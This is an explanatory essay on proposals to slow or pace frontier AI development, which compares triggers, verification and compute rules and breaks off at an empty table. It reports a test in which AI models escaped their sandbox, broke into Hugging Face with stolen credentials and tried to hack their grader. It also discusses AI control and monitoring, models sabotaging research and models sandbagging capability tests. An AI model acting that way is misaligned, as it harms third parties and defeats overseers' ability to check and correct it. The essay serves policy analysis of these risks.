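# What a slowdown of frontier AI development could make possible

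## What a slowdown is and why its purpose is disputed

A slowdown of frontier AI development is any deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable AI systems become more capable. A government can impose one by law, several governments can agree on one by treaty, companies can coordinate one, or a single company can slow its own work. The slowdowns under discussion in 2026 would last from two weeks to several decades. Their advocates have very different ideas about what to do with the extra time.

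*Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models at a given time, including those a company uses only internally. Developers train and run these models on *compute*, which is processing power measured in chips or operations. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Misalignment can be hard to notice. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it may not show until a system gets more autonomy or capability.

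Much of the current alarm is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors, so that each generation might build the next faster than people could. An *intelligence explosion* is the very fast progress that could follow once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. It could lead to *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

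A *pause* is a slowdown in which frontier capabilities stop rising for a time. *Pacing*, a term that came into use in 2026, means controlling when developers build AI above a given capability level, without necessarily stopping them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses it in this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to keep training models but to take adequate time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. The choice of word matters politically. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said of the AI company employees who signed a letter on pacing that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan).

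### The question put to the 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit. The labs did not stop. *Coordinated pausing*, a paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed an alternative to a fixed term, in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities and a pause begins each time a model fails.

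Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say how the extra time would be used. Models that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little to study if they wanted to learn how such behaviour arises and how to train it away. He compares studying it in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show this behaviour, so researchers can now examine it directly. If a slowdown gave developers even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to work on alignment, he believes the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. He says a slowdown would also give the public time to deliberate about how it wants the technology used.

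This argument is stronger for alignment research than for governance. People don't need a deceptive model to practise on in order to develop audit bodies, reporting rules and methods for checking that a rival has slowed down, and they could have started in 2023. In July 2026 Amodei himself signed a statement that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI. One can accept his point about bacteria and still think that people wasted three years they could have spent building these institutions.

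### From the July letter to the November essay

OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that two of its models had attacked another company during a test. By Nolan's account, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype broke out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Several outside experts believed the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. At the end of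 July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold had been crossed.

The letter Wildeford was describing, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, soon after this disclosure. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. The letter later reached 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It asks only that the US government support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". The signatories want the option to slow down, but they do not ask anyone to do so now. They explain that no company or country can easily create this option alone, because each is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself.

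The signatories' personal comments show how differently that request can be interpreted. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a deadly race and says that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down". Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, thinks that pacing can work only as an international effort and warns that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The common text of *Pacing the Frontier* says the time is for emerging risks, security measures and stronger oversight, but does not rank them or estimate how long any of them would take.

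In September, Amodei went further and called for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he points to the Hugging Face incident, in which he says a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its own members for the group's success, and tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

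That forecast is Amodei's judgement, and it assumes a swarm with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment. If alignment improved as fast as capability, the forecast would fail and there would be less need to slow down. He argues for pacing because he thinks alignment will not keep up at the current speed.

He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a candidate, and bank supervisors who work inside the banks as a precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
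2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps would slow the industry as a whole. The first makes a promise to slow down checkable.

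The US government responded on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a text of one page plus signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his word for AI, and on the same day he made it the federal government's preferred term, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The accord therefore concerns AI in general, not superintelligence in the older sense, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*.

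Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the document at length, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories accept four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems;
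- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they reveal.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to update their standards, and they say it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. None of the four layers limits how fast capabilities may rise. The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, but an auditor who assesses a company's controls does not necessarily see as much of its training runs as an employee does. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

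The signatories and their allies read the accord differently. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, says the companies are already accepting responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Pichai called the moment historic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu adds that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time.

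Little has happened between Washington and Beijing. In September, around a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But a few days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described the refusal in its headline as coming despite progress at the summit with Xi Jinping.

In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a US law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give evaluators a place inside the company. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and it would pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first,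 that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, disputes the last of Amodei's three reasons. He says that Amodei has to believe well-run companies can reduce the risk to an acceptable level with moderate caution, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he doubts they will do the same for superintelligence, and he considers even the standard Anthropic sets for the industry badly inadequate. Much of the dispute over a slowdown's purpose stems from this disagreement about whether careful engineering is enough. If it is, a year or two may be enough time. Otherwise, a short slowdown would only delay the danger,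 and it would take far more time, or a different use of that time, to remove it.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

AI already does a substantial part of AI research. In June, Nolan reports, Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A slowdown that halved Anthropic's rate of progress would therefore do little more than cancel the speedup from AI. Models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though Amodei expects that they could soon do so.

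The actual slowdown so far has been small. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times notes that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. As a concrete example of what extra time can be used for, the company says it moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's defence that six weeks is "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is a small fraction of the year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

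The accord now has deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies, with SpaceX now replacing Musk's xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold their first board reviews by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

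Those who want more time than this would spend it in several ways, and some plans combine them. The most detailed is Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a verified US-China slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040. The main candidates are:

- safety research on the models that exist now, before more capable ones arrive;
- an agreement between the United States and China, with ways for each to check on the other;
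- a different route to more capable AI, through a deliberate choice between growth in hardware and growth in algorithms;
- wider control of the technology, and a society better prepared for it;
- a halt of decades, long enough to enhance human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence.

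## The parts of a slowdown proposal

A complete slowdown proposal has to specify eight things: what triggers the slowdown, whom and what it covers, which activity it limits, how long it lasts, how to use the extra time, how to check compliance, what happens to violators, and how the slowdown ends. These choices depend on each other, so a gap in one can undermine the rest.

### Why each part matters

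Some proposals would start at once, while others wait for a trigger. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the trigger is a model failing a test for dangerous capabilities. IFP, a Washington think tank, would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and act if one of them crosses a threshold. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from August 2026, uses a milestone called Automated Coder, at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Team members' median estimates for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. If a proposal says "later" but names no trigger, people can agree to it without ever having to act. A named milestone helps, but the government may still change its mind, or people may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has passed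 more dangerous ones.

A slowdown's coverage determines who can overtake the participants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and no one else was held back, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Coverage also has to include models that companies don't release, because a rule that applied only to released products would let a company build a stronger model in private and use it to speed up its own research.

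Choosing which activity to limit is hard because developers make AI more capable both by using more compute and by finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this historical rate continues, a developer limited to *C* operations can, after *t* years, train a model that would have taken about *C* × 3ᵗ operations when the limit began. The MIRI draft caps training at 10²⁴ operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. At the historical rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 under the cap after about 15 months, and after five years could train a model that would originally have taken 243 times as many operations as the cap allows. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms.

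The length of a slowdown has to fit what people will use it for. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, says a decade would probably be too short for humans alone to solve alignment. If he is right, a six-month pause for alignment research cannot achieve its purpose, however well governments enforce it. If a proposal sets the length but leaves the use open, companies barred from spending compute on new frontier models could use their chips to serve more customers or to do safety research, and only the safety research would directly help make the next model safer.

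Checking compliance matters most between rivals. Scher and colleagues expect that under a voluntary scheme, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Each would then have a reason to cheat first. But inspectors can only reveal violations. They can't stop a government that openly leaves the deal and starts training, so a proposal also needs consequences. The MIRI draft begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions and allows countries to escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. Under the voluntary White House accord, a company whose auditor finds a failing may be embarrassed but has broken no law.

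The last part is the exit condition, the test that developers must pass before governments relax or end the slowdown. Without one, a deadline, an election or a quarrel between the parties is likely to end the slowdown, whether or not AI has become any safer. The slowdown could then even leave the world worse off, because chips may have piled up in the meantime and the race would resume faster.

### Plan A from the deal to superintelligence

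The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a story told year by year up to 2040, with over a dozen supplements on the details. The plan is meant to avoid a future in which superintelligence arrives in 2030. *AI 2040*, the announcement of the plan, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he still prefers the plan to every alternative he knows.

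Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, explains that Plan A assumes the United States makes only good decisions. Everyone else behaves as they naturally would, including trying to thwart the United States when they would benefit.

In the scenario, a series of alarming AI advances convinces the US government that it is losing control. In 2028 or 2029, the president proposes joint rules to China. China accepts partly because it shares the worry and partly because it is behind and would benefit from rules that kept the two countries level.

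*Declaring compute.* Each country declares its AI chips and moves them to licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors can inspect. The paper estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and assumes that China hides the rest and uses them for a covert project. The plan has to achieve its aims before that project reaches an intelligence explosion, which the paper calculates would take more than a decade.

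*Halting training.* For about six months in 2029, nobody trains new frontier models. The parties modify data centres so that the chips can only run existing models (inference). People can keep using chatbots while governments negotiate rules for the next stage. The technology for monitoring data centres was not ready when the plan came out, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that preparing it would take one to two years. A government that ordered it only once the crisis came would have to halt AI by cruder means.

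*Training again under shared rules.* In the early 2030s, existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, start building more capable models in the monitored data centres. A ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and the two countries raise it together and by the same amount. Each government, rather than a global regulator, regulates its own companies, and each can see what the other's companies are doing. Under *total research transparency*, companies publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, but customers' conversations stay private. This lets companies in several countries reach the same level.

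The plan is not meant to make this stage as slow as possible, mainly for fear that too much caution would cause the deal to collapse. Astral Codex Ten points to arms control, where the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another worry is that chips and algorithms will improve until a university's computers are enough to train dangerous AI, at which point no inspector could find every violator. Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help prevent, although this argument is not in the plan's main text.

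*Stopping at the level of the best human experts.* In the mid-2030s, the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising. The AIs of this period are about as capable as top human experts, but they are cheaper, work much faster and exist in enormous numbers. They change the economy so much that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The case for safety relies on *control*, which means preventing AIs from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned and want to. The connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying out a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human monitors. These measures are not expected to contain a superintelligence, so developers stop before building one and put the expert-level AIs to work on alignment.

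If the AIs have not solved alignment, Plan A allows the stop to continue indefinitely. But a longer stop conflicts with the reasons for moving quickly in the early 2030s, because each extra year brings a covert project closer to success and gives the treaty another chance to fail. The parties might have to choose between relying on an AI they do not yet trust and extending a deal that may not last. The schedule is also tight, since Astral Codex Ten describes about ten years of alignment work at this level, but only about five years separate the mid-2030s from the next stage.

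*Handing over some powers.* Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, governments give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make ordinary policy. The reasoning is that, with aligned AI, the remaining danger comes from people. For example, if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

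*Building superintelligence.* An alignment method good enough for expert-level AI may fail for something far more capable, so this stage requires stronger evidence than the handover. In the story, the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon after the handover, still in 2040. Scott Alexander admits on Astral Codex Ten that this timing is for the sake of the narrative, and he thinks that if the AIs concluded they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them until 2100. The date in the plan's title is therefore partly a storytelling choice.

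### Testing a policy by writing out its future

Plan A is written as a story to test its own policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project published earlier, explains the method. Someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible future in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. If no plausible version turns out well, the policy is probably flawed.

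The proposal to "beat China to human-level AI" doesn't specify what the United States should do if it wins. With a year before China catches up, it could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access, or simply enjoy a year of fast growth. Legal liability for AI companies has a different problem. Suppose a US company has an AI that speeds up its research 50-fold and may be misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control, or shut the AI down and lose its lead. A liability law passed a year earlier does little to help it out of that choice, though such a law could be useful against other dangers.

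The method also exposed a mistake in Plan A. In the draft, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. But a robust pause would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. The revised Plan A adds a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and moves verification up its list of things to do now. An abstract argument for a verified pause might never have shown that the technology would not be ready in time.

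A good story is still weak evidence that a plan will work. The authors compare it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but should not treat as enough reason to hire the builder. A story has to follow one path, and writing that something happens "with 38% probability" is awkward. Readers may not be able to tell which details matter, and writers may come to believe in a future because they have spent so long imagining it.

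Plan A also applies the method's most useful question, whether a government would want to sign, only to China. It assumes that Washington chooses well. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan never considers a US government takeover of the AI companies, although the political motives for one would be strong. Another, on the earlier article, doubted that anyone should model governments as rational actors when leaders act on ego or whim. Both objections concern how the United States would reach the deal, and they do less to weaken the argument that the deal would be worth having.

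### Five proposals compared

The table compares five proposals on all eight parts. "Blank" means the proposal does not settle that part. The row for Amodei covers the three steps he set out in September, before he outlined a law.

| Proposal | Trigger | Coverage | Limited activity | Length | Use of the time | Checking | Violators | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Immediate | All AI labs | Training models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Shared safety protocols | No method given | Blank | No test given |
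| Amodei's three steps | First step at once; others when agreed | Frontier companies in democracies, then other countries | Unchecked progress; limit not set | Hopes for a year or two | Alignment, public debate | Evaluators inside companies | Blank | Blank |
| AI Futures Project's domestic proposals | Automated Coder at the latest; pilots now | US frontier companies | Several options, including a limit on research compute | About a year if China does not follow | Safety research, better security | Auditors inside companies | Penalties not specified | International deal, or speeding up if China is about to lead |
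| MIRI draft agreement | As soon as states agree | United States, China and as many others as possible | Large training runs and some research | Possibly decades | Alignment and other AI risks | Chip tracking, inspections | Sanctions, then escalation | Possible conditions only |
| Plan A | Alarm in Washington, about 2028–29 | United States and China, then others | Capabilities above a shared ceiling | To about 2040, or longer | Alignment, spreading AI widely | Declared chips, audits, open research | Loss of data centres built under the deal | Great confidence in alignment |

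The proposals are weakest on how to deal with violators. The 2023 letter and Amodei's three steps include nothing on this, and the domestic proposals mention harsh penalties without specifying any. This gap is less serious for a domestic rule, because a government can write penalties into law. Countries have no such authority over each other, so Plan A would have each side lose its new data centres if the deal broke down.

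A proposal can deliberately leave open when a halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait until alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, but they leave the exact conditions open to debate. Setting a fixed end date would require knowing how hard alignment is. They argue that nobody knows this, so the world should prepare for a long halt even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is enough. The drawback is that governments would have to accept heavy restrictions without knowing what conditions would lift them.

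Plan A has an entry in every column, but it lacks a way to get started in a country that does not reliably make good decisions. In the story, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. By late July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo had changed his mind and thought the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so this would slow both countries even before they had a deal.

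### Slowing down now and building the option to slow down later

The table leaves out *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI company employees' letter of July 2026, because the letter asks only for the tools to slow down later. Mowshowitz strongly endorses that request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Proposals of this kind can leave the length and ending of a slowdown open, because nobody is slowing down yet. They are also relatively cheap. 80,000 Hours estimates that verification hardware for a US-China deal would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

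Preparation matters much more between countries than within one. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require domestic companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. If the United States and China tried to do the same without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while to convince the other that it had stopped.

Even so, governments can spend money on an option and never use it. IFP tries to reduce this risk by attaching consequences to its thresholds in advance. If automated AI research crosses one, incentives would move compute and staff away from the dangerous activity and towards putting AI to wider use or making further automation safer. How much this differs from keeping the option open depends on whether the incentives take effect automatically or need a new political decision.

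Scher and colleagues argue against waiting at all. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that plans to stop just in time may stop too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as regulate training, which requires more intrusive supervision. Waiting also lets chips spread to more places and gives states more time to build secret facilities.

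The main argument for waiting to slow down is that the United States can delay only so long before China catches up, and may need that delay more later, when models are more dangerous. Some members of the AI Futures Project think that slowing aggressively in 2026 would clearly be good in expectation, while others consider it neutral or weakly good.

They all support starting with a moderate version, which would slow companies a little and help governments learn how to do more. Their preferred pilot would require companies to spend 5–20% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. They would start near 5%, so that the pilot would do no harm even if companies diverted all of that compute to making their models more capable.

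## How much time each kind of rule buys

Most rules for slowing a company's AI research either take compute away from that research or keep the company's newest models from helping with it. Taking compute away slows progress immediately, while keeping new models out matters more later, when AI does most of the research.

### A temporary stop

The bluntest rule temporarily stops all capability gains, in both internal and released models. The AI Futures Project would enforce it by requiring companies to use their chips only for *external inference*, which means running existing models for customers, and to leave the rest idle. Auditors would only need to check whether a company was running a research project, not judge the project's purpose. A company could still prepare for the restart by generating training data in advance, and its human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more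 cheaply.

A pause delays new models by roughly its own length, but companies may catch up afterwards with the chips and ideas they have collected in the meantime. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period begins may add no time to that period and could even shorten it. Because nobody can time a pause precisely, the paper favours controls that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

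The AI Futures Project sees a stop as a way to buy time until better rules are ready, ideally a direct limit on the risk each company creates. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects politicians to choose a measure this blunt if nobody has prepared an alternative.

### Reserved shares for customers and safety research

A milder option lets training continue with much less compute. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on external inference and at least 25% on published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would still earn money from customers, and they could meet the safety share by donating compute to nonprofits.

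Auditors with wide access inside each company would check the shares. The 70% rule has a loophole, because work for a customer can feed back into research. An outside firm could use the model to generate training data and sell it back to the company, or the company could train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to train on either kind of data, and thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh.

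The safety share is harder to police. Much research makes models both safer and more capable, and a company knows far better than a regulator which effect it is after. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors make companies publish this research instead of trying to sort it into safety and capabilities work. A company that used its safety compute to make models more capable would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor. Companies could withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, but auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability gains were published.

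This removes much of the reason to cheat, but it does not stop published capability research from speeding up the whole industry, including companies in China. It also gives companies a reason to keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, which makes the results less relevant to frontier models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this second problem and proposes, as a fallback, that auditors confirm the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using the findings to improve its own models. The auditors would then have to make some of the judgements that publication was supposed to avoid.

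Whether a safety share buys any time depends on where the compute comes from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, new capabilities arrive later if the extra safety compute comes from capability research, but on the same dates as before if it comes from customers.

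Safety research can still help without a delay. In a version of Gan's model where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, concentrating extra safety research early, at customers' expense, cuts the chance to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result for the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. The finding depends on assumptions about how much safety research achieves per unit of compute, which is among the least certain things in the debate.

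### A cap on research compute

A government could also cap the share of compute that a company uses for capability research and let the company choose what to do with the rest. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In the paper's example of a company without a cap, capability research uses 64% of compute and serving customers uses 19%.

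The proposed checking system starts with a log of every job on the company's chips, including who ran it, what data it used and how many chip-hours it took. People and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company publishes the totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. The report also describes a random sample of the projects that the company did not count as capability research.

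Under Larsen and Dean's rule, unlike the publication rule, a job counts as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. This closes a loophole, but safety projects that also improve capabilities then have to compete with training runs for scarce compute.

A company could evade the cap by doing research on chips left out of its accounts or by labelling research as something else. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

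Leicht objects that limits on inputs generally seem fairly easy to game. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a compute cap has a weakness even if companies comply, because some uses of compute improve a model much more than others. Training a model to reason step by step, for example, often gives more capability per operation than other training late in development. A company under a cap would move its remaining research compute to the most effective uses.

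A simple equation shows roughly how far a cap slows research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

*L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is research compute. Cutting *C* from 64% to 15% of a company's total, with labour unchanged, reduces the rate of progress to (15/64)⁰·⁴⁵, or about 52% of what it was. Labour would probably shrink too, because AI agents run on the same capped compute. If AI did all the research and its labour shrank in proportion, progress would fall to 23%.

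The cut also wears off if the company keeps buying chips. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), assumes that compute multiplies by about 2.8 each year. At that rate, after about 17 months, 15% of the company's compute would equal the amount it originally used for research. A fixed percentage therefore causes a large slowdown that fades unless the government keeps lowering the cap.

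Slowing the growth of compute itself would have a more lasting effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates that if compute grew half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, would also grow half as fast. IFP reports that this length has been doubling about every seven months in software engineering, so the doubling time would become about 14 months. But the calculation assumes that AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone. If it can, progress could accelerate even while compute grew slowly.

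### Age limits and waiting periods

Other rules restrict the AI systems that help with research. The AI Futures Project's best guess in August was that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period works the same way but would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic's trial is shorter, at 14 days. A government could also set a capability limit and bar any model above it from AI research.

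During the wait, a company can still sell the new model. The public might then get a model before the company uses it to build the next one, which would be unusual and would give outsiders time to find problems. The wait would also delay any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research or train a successor to share its aims. If AI turns out not to speed up research much, the wait would barely slow the company, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose the rule.

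Enforcement is difficult because auditors have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project would also like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, and a company could abuse any of these exceptions. A rule with a fixed capability level also requires auditors to measure capability, and a company could train a model to do badly on the test. Auditors might catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores jump.

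Auditors also have to account for all of the company's compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could run the new model on hidden chips, or let a customer do research with it and pass the results back. It could also use a rival's newest model. Enforcing a waiting period therefore requires much the same records as enforcing a compute cap.

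This example shows why a wait after every model compounds. Suppose each new model takes 12 months of work at the speed of unaided researchers, model 1 doubles their speed, and every later model doubles it again. Researchers using model 1 then finish model 2 in six months. With model 2 they work at four times the unaided speed, so model 3 takes three months.

With a two-month wait after model 2, researchers keep using model 1 for those two months and get through 4 of the 12 months of work. They then switch to model 2 and finish the other 8 in two more months. Model 3 takes four months instead of three, so the two-month wait delays it by only one month.

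The table gives the month in which each model is finished.

| Model | No rule | Wait after model 2 only | Wait after every model from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15.0 |

A single wait before using a new model delays every later model by one month. If the company has to wait before using each new model, the delay reaches 3.4 months by model 6. By then the company is producing models faster than the rule lets it use them, so researchers build model 5 entirely with model 3.

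A wait of *W* months delays research by *W*(1 − 1/*r*) months, where *r* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. This holds as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready. If the new model speeds up research only slightly, the delay is very small.

The example leaves out the limits on real research. Without a rule, the time between the company's models would keep halving, and it would finish infinitely many models by month 12. Real experiments need chips and time, however good the AI running them is.

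### The modelled delays

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for Amodei's waiting period and for Anthropic's two voluntary steps. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's estimate for a compute cap.

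| Rule | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
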